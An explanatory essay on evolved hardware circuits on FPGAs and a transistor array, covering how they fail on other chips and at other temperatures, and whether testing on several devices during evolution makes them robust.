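Even if all these conditions had matched, comparing one run of each kind would reveal little about how much extra search robustness required. Evolutionary searches depend on lucky mutations, so two runs of the same program can take very different times. If one robust search took three times as many candidates as one ordinary search, and each success came from a single rare event with an exponentially distributed waiting time, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 0.08 to 117. Assuming a single event is extreme, since the 1996 circuit improved in several stages. If each search consisted of five equally difficult steps, the interval would narrow to about 0.8 to 11, which still includes the possibility that robustness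 required no extra search.

### A comparison that would isolate it

To measure how much extra search robustness requires, an experimenter would run the same search many times and change only the conditions in which it tests the candidates. Half the runs would score each circuit on one chip at one temperature, and the other half would take the worst score from four chips at four temperatures. Everything else would stay the same, including the mutation rule, the tones, the penalty and the access to a clock. Both halves should use the same starting circuits, so that a lucky start doesn't favour either.

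The experimenter should divide the one-chip runs equally among the four chips. If all of them used the same chip, it might happen to be the easiest one, and the comparison would overstate how much extra search the four-chip runs needed.

The experimenter would also have to define success in advance, for example as 95% of the highest possible score in a long test on every chip used in that run. Search effort is then the number of candidates tested before a circuit first passes. Runs need a fixed limit on candidates, and those that never pass have to stay in the analysis, because dropping them would make the harder search look shorter than it was. Testing the best circuits from the one-chip runs on all four chips would show how often robustness requires no extra search.

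Repeating both halves with the clock switched off would show whether the clock lowers the price.

With exponential waiting times, estimating the ratio to within a factor of two takes about sixteen runs of each kind. If every run used the short tests of 2000 and lasted 14.5 days, sixteen four-chip runs would take 232 days on one apparatus. The one-chip runs would take 58 days, because the apparatus could run four at a time. Repeating both sets without the clock would bring the total to 580 days, or about 1.6 years.

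A faster task would shorten the comparison. Thompson pointed out in 1996 that audio tones are slow to test and that evolution can go much faster on high-speed signals. Tones of 10 kHz and 100 kHz, each lasting 10 milliseconds, would give a circuit as many cycles per test as in 2000, in a tenth of the time. The comparison would then take about 58 days, if loading the circuits didn't become the bottleneck.

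## Do evolved circuits on other chips show the same fragility, and has testing on several devices helped?

Evolved circuits on other chips have proved fragile too. One oscillator on a modern FPGA failed completely on two of the three new chips tried. There is less evidence that wider testing helps. The best evidence comes from a transistor array at Sussex, where circuits evolved in one half of the chip failed in the other, but circuits tested in both halves during evolution worked in both. However, the researchers had only one such chip, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the four-FPGA experiment of 2000.

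### Oscillators at Bell Labs

An oscillator switches its output between low and high without an input. Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous produced such circuits at Bell Labs by intrinsic evolution on an FPGA (*Evolving oscillators in silico*, 1999). They had presented earlier work on evolved oscillators, *Evolution of Astable Multivibrators in Silico* (1998), at the same Lausanne conference as Thompson's five-chip experiment.

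The evolved oscillators came close to their preset target frequencies. But according to the abstract of *Evolving oscillators in silico*, their frequencies were sensitive to temperature and to the piece of silicon they ran on. The researchers considered this sensitivity bad for conventional products but possibly useful for adaptive computing.

The abstract doesn't give the size of these changes. Any oscillator that takes its timing from gate delays, even one designed by an engineer, will run at a slightly different speed on another chip or at another temperature, so a change of a few percent would be ordinary drift. But a change by a factor of two would suggest that the circuit relied on something much less stable than gate delays, as the original tone discriminator apparently did.

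The oscillators also met their targets by aliasing a harmonic, a whole multiple of the target frequency. Aliasing happens when equipment reads a signal too seldom to follow it. In an invented example, suppose the equipment takes a million readings a second and the target is 100 kHz. A 1.1 MHz wave, the eleventh harmonic, completes 1.1 cycles between readings, so its readings look the same as those of a 100 kHz wave, which completes 0.1 of a cycle. If heat slows the oscillator by 1%, to 1.089 MHz, the apparent frequency falls by 11%, to 89 kHz. Aliasing can therefore make ordinary drift look much worse than it is. Testing on more chips would not stop circuits from evolving to rely on aliasing if the equipment read every chip at the same rate.

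Huelsbergen and colleagues also found that running the FPGA below its specified voltage often produced more and better solutions. Circuits evolved this way may be harder to copy to other chips or to run at other temperatures, because gate delays generally vary more between transistors and with temperature when the voltage is low.

### The loss of the XC6200 and the decoding of the iCE40

Few people could follow up these experiments because Xilinx soon discontinued the XC6200 series, which included Thompson's chip. Whitley and colleagues explain that the series' configuration format was public, so experimenters could look up what each bit did. FPGA manufacturers later stopped publishing their formats and began to encrypt the configuration files, for cost and security reasons.

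A program can still flip bits in an undocumented file, but the experimenter doesn't know which cell or wire has changed. On many FPGAs, random bits can also connect two outputs and damage the chip, which couldn't happen on the XC6216. Some researchers built a small configurable circuit out of an FPGA's ordinary logic and used evolution to set its switches. This doesn't require knowing the chip's file format, but evolution can then choose only among the parts the designer has laid out and can make much less use of the chip's physics.

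Other writers attribute the decline to slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Whitley and colleagues think these explanations give too little weight to the loss of the chip. An open format would not have removed either problem, since Thompson needed two to three weeks to evolve a circuit of a hundred cells even with the XC6216. But without a documented chip, researchers could hardly find out whether these problems could be solved.

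In 2015, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser demonstrated that they had decoded the Lattice iCE40's configuration format. They had not done this for circuit evolution, but it again gave experimenters a chip whose configuration format was documented.

The iCE40 is not a direct replacement for the XC6216. Whitley and colleagues used its largest unbroken group of logic blocks, a 6 × 16 strip of 96, which is close to Thompson's hundred cells in number but not in shape. Each block has 864 configuration bits and contains eight logic elements. To keep the search manageable, they switched off all but one element per block and limited each block to connections from two of its eight nearest neighbours at a time. They also stopped blocks from passing a signal through while computing something else, although the XC6216's cells could do both at once.

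### One hand-made oscillator on four chips

Before testing evolved circuits, Whitley and colleagues measured how much iCE40 FPGAs of the same model differ. They designed an oscillator by hand, connecting all 96 blocks in a ring so that each passed its signal to the next. They loaded it onto four of the FPGAs, each of which first warmed up to its normal operating temperature in a room at 20 °C and 45% humidity.

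| FPGA | Frequency | Difference from FPGA 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.503 MHz | – |
| 2 | 9.912 MHz | +409 kHz (4.3%) |
| 3 | 9.538 MHz | +35 kHz (0.4%) |
| 4 | 9.365 MHz | −138 kHz (1.5%) |

The paper's text swaps FPGAs 2 and 4 and gives 148 kHz where the table implies 138.

Whitley and colleagues set every block to an AND function. A ring of ideal AND gates has no inversion to keep it switching, so it is not obvious why theirs oscillated. They call it an analogue oscillator but don't explain this. The comparison between chips is still useful because all four had the same configuration.

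The fastest chip ran 5.8% faster than the slowest. That difference would make an oscillator too inaccurate for exact timekeeping, but it would hardly affect a circuit that has to tell 1 kHz from 10 kHz. If evolved circuits took their timing from ordinary delays, most should still work on another chip, only slightly faster or slower.

### An evolved oscillator on three new chips

Whitley and colleagues then evolved a pulse oscillator without a clock, following one of Thompson's early tasks. A microcontroller counted the pulses in one second, and each candidate scored 1 / |f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the count. The score rises faster as the count nears the target, from 0.01 for a miss of 100 pulses to 0.25 for a miss of four and 1 for a miss of one. The best score took 70 generations to reach a quarter of the maximum, then reached the maximum within five more.

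Luck may explain much of the jump. When the researchers measured the best final circuit repeatedly, its frequency missed the target by as much as 100 Hz in either direction. A circuit this unsteady can get a perfect score in one second and 0.01 in another, and the program favours whichever candidate happened to hit the target. The circuit's output stayed high except for brief dips at irregular intervals, and the microcontroller counted a pulse each time the voltage rose again.

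Since the frequency varied even on the original chip, Whitley and colleagues tested only whether the circuit would work at all on other chips of the same model. It gave no measurable output on two of them and a stronger signal, at 30 ± 5 kHz, on a third. They describe the task as a reproduction of Thompson's millisecond oscillator, which implies a target near 1 kHz, so the circuit probably oscillated about thirty times too fast on the third chip.

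The hand-made ring had varied by only 5.8%. The evolved circuit must therefore have depended on something that differs between chips far more than the overall speed of their cells, or on a delicate balance that a small difference could upset. During evolution, it was tested on only one chip, so the score didn't penalize either dependence. But this was one circuit on three new chips, and its two failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

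Temperature also had a large effect. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to about 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to 0 volts. It returned to normal as the chip cooled. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed to nearly its usual temperature.

Longer gate delays can't explain the rise in frequency, because they would have slowed the oscillator. Leaking charge, the suspected timer in the 1996 tone discriminator, can't easily explain it either. If leakage doubles every 10 °C, heating a chip from 20 °C to 62 °C would increase leakage about eighteenfold, not hundreds or thousands of times. Perhaps the heat made the circuit switch to a different feedback loop. A rise of three or four orders of magnitude from 1 kHz would bring the frequency to 1–10 MHz, and the hand-made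 ring shows that loops on this chip can run that fast.

### Two halves of a transistor array

None of these oscillators had to work in more than one place during evolution. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, compared circuits evolved with and without that requirement.

Their chip, built at Heidelberg University, was a field-programmable transistor array. It had 256 cells in a 16 × 16 grid, and each acted as a single transistor whose dimensions and connections evolution could set. The chip had no ready-made logic gates, and its circuits could work with any voltage between 0 and 5 volts.

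The circuits had to steer a small wheeled robot around an arena without hitting anything. They received signals from the robot's six infrared proximity sensors and controlled its two motors. A computer simulated the robot and the arena during evolution, but each candidate circuit ran on the real chip.

Garvie and colleagues first confined evolution to the top half of the array. In the run they describe, after 300 generations the robot turned in a widening spiral until it drove laps of the arena. They then moved the circuit to the bottom half, using the matching pins, and the robot only spun on the spot. They repeated the experiment ten times, and every controller worked in the top half and failed in the bottom half.

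In the other version of the experiment, the program placed the circuit at random in the top or bottom half for each trial. All ten runs produced controllers that worked in both halves. The example they describe took 500 generations to evolve and steered the robot the same way from either half.

This is better evidence for the method than anything reported from the FPGA experiments, because only the place of testing changed, while the task, chip and search algorithm stayed the same. If testing in both halves had made no difference, the chance of ten successes with it and ten failures without it would be about one in 185,000.

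The score probably helped as well. Each controller had several trials, normally six, and its weakest trials counted most:

```
F = 2 / (N × (N + 1)) × (1 × f1 + 2 × f2 + ... + N × fN)
```

Here N is the number of trials, f1 is the best trial's score and fN is the worst trial's. With six trials, the worst score has 29% of the total weight and the best has about 5%.

Suppose a specialist scores 1 on three trials in the top half and 0 on three in the bottom half, while a generalist scores 0.4 on all six. The mean favours the specialist, by 0.5 to 0.4, but the weighted score favours the generalist, by 0.40 to 0.29. If the specialist then improves from 0 to 0.1 on one of the bottom trials, its weighted score rises by about 0.02, while its minimum stays at 0. The formula therefore emphasises the worst results but still rewards early progress. The main drawback of scoring by the minimum alone is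 that it can miss such progress.

Random placement could have made the scores unfair, since a circuit specialised for the top half might have been placed there in every trial. Garvie and colleagues therefore gave all candidates in a generation the same sequence of random conditions. With six trials, one generation in 32 would still test every candidate in only one half, but a specialist that benefited would usually lose its advantage in the next generation.

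The example that worked in both halves took two-thirds more generations than the one confined to the top half, or 15,000 candidates against 9,000 with populations of 30. These figures come from one run of each kind. Averages over the ten runs would have given a better estimate of the extra search, but the paper doesn't report them.

### How two halves differ from two chips

Garvie and colleagues thought their result strongly suggested that the method would also work despite differences between chips, but they could not test this because they had only one chip.

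Moving a circuit within one chip exposes it to mismatches between individual transistors, but not to shifts that affect a whole chip. A controller could work in both halves of one array and still fail on another array whose transistors all conduct slightly more strongly. Changing the chip's temperature or supply voltage would have imitated some of these shifts, but Garvie and colleagues report no such test of the controllers.

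There was no held-out region either, since both halves of the array had been used in selection. The experimenters could have created one without a new chip by moving each finished circuit down four rows instead of eight, which the pins along the array's sides would have allowed. Every part of the circuit would then have occupied a transistor it had never used before.

The failures in the bottom half don't prove that the transistors caused them, because moving the circuit also changed the pins and their supporting electronics. This matters little in practice, since moving a circuit to a new chip would change the pins too.

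The same paper has better held-out evidence that varying the robot's surroundings during evolution produces tolerance of new ones. In a harder task, a controller had to find a coloured target in a maze, and the simulation varied the positions and colours of the obstacles from trial to trial. The best controller from a typical run also found the target in altered mazes not used during evolution, and on the real robot it scored 93% of its simulated fitness. This result doesn't show that testing on several chips would produce tolerance of new chips.

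### Charge left over from earlier tests

Garvie and colleagues also found a kind of fragility unrelated to moving a circuit. When they evolved circuits on the same array to tell the spoken word "charge" from "move", the fitness of the whole population sometimes dropped suddenly in early runs.

They found that some circuits scored higher after repeated tests, most likely because charge had built up in stray capacitances on the chip. These circuits spread through the population until a new variant discharged the capacitance, and then the scores fell. Other circuits got worse the longer the program tested them.

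The remedy was to load random configurations onto the chip between tests. A circuit could then no longer depend on charge left by related circuits tested before it, and all the solutions found after this change kept their fitness over long tests.

Varying the test conditions has also helped circuits tolerate deliberately introduced faults. In *Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware*, Canham and Tyrrell included faults in the fitness tests of a simple oscillator on a Xilinx FPGA and reported a twelvefold increase in fault tolerance over a control.

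### Later work on the iCE40

In 2021 Whitley and colleagues said they were recreating the tone discriminator. A different paper, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), describes a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40 in a replication of Thompson's 1996 experiment. The result shows that the task does not need the XC6216. The paper's abstract mentions no tests on other chips or at other temperatures, so it leaves open whether this discriminator is as fragile as the original.

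The new system could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as earlier approaches. If that is a comparison with the 3.5-second uploads of Whitley and colleagues, each upload took about 27 milliseconds, and loading as many candidates as Thompson tested in 1996 would take less than two hours instead of ten days. At that speed, loading four chips one after another would take about a tenth of a second per candidate, so upload time need no longer rule out testing on several chips.

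The available software does not yet support such tests directly. *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source toolchain for the iCE40 that lists Whitley as its contact, can score a circuit by its pulse count, how much its output voltage varies, or both. Its instructions list no score for distinguishing tones and describe a set-up with one FPGA and one microcontroller. A user can start from an existing population, as Thompson did in 1998, but would have to write code to load each candidate onto several boards and combine the results.

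No published experiment from 2023 to 2026 seems to have scored each candidate circuit on several FPGAs or at several temperatures, although work in such a small field is easy to miss. Equipment is no longer the obstacle it was when the XC6200 disappeared. Whitley and colleagues describe the iCE40 as inexpensive and widely available, so a laboratory could evolve a circuit on four boards and try it on dozens of others.
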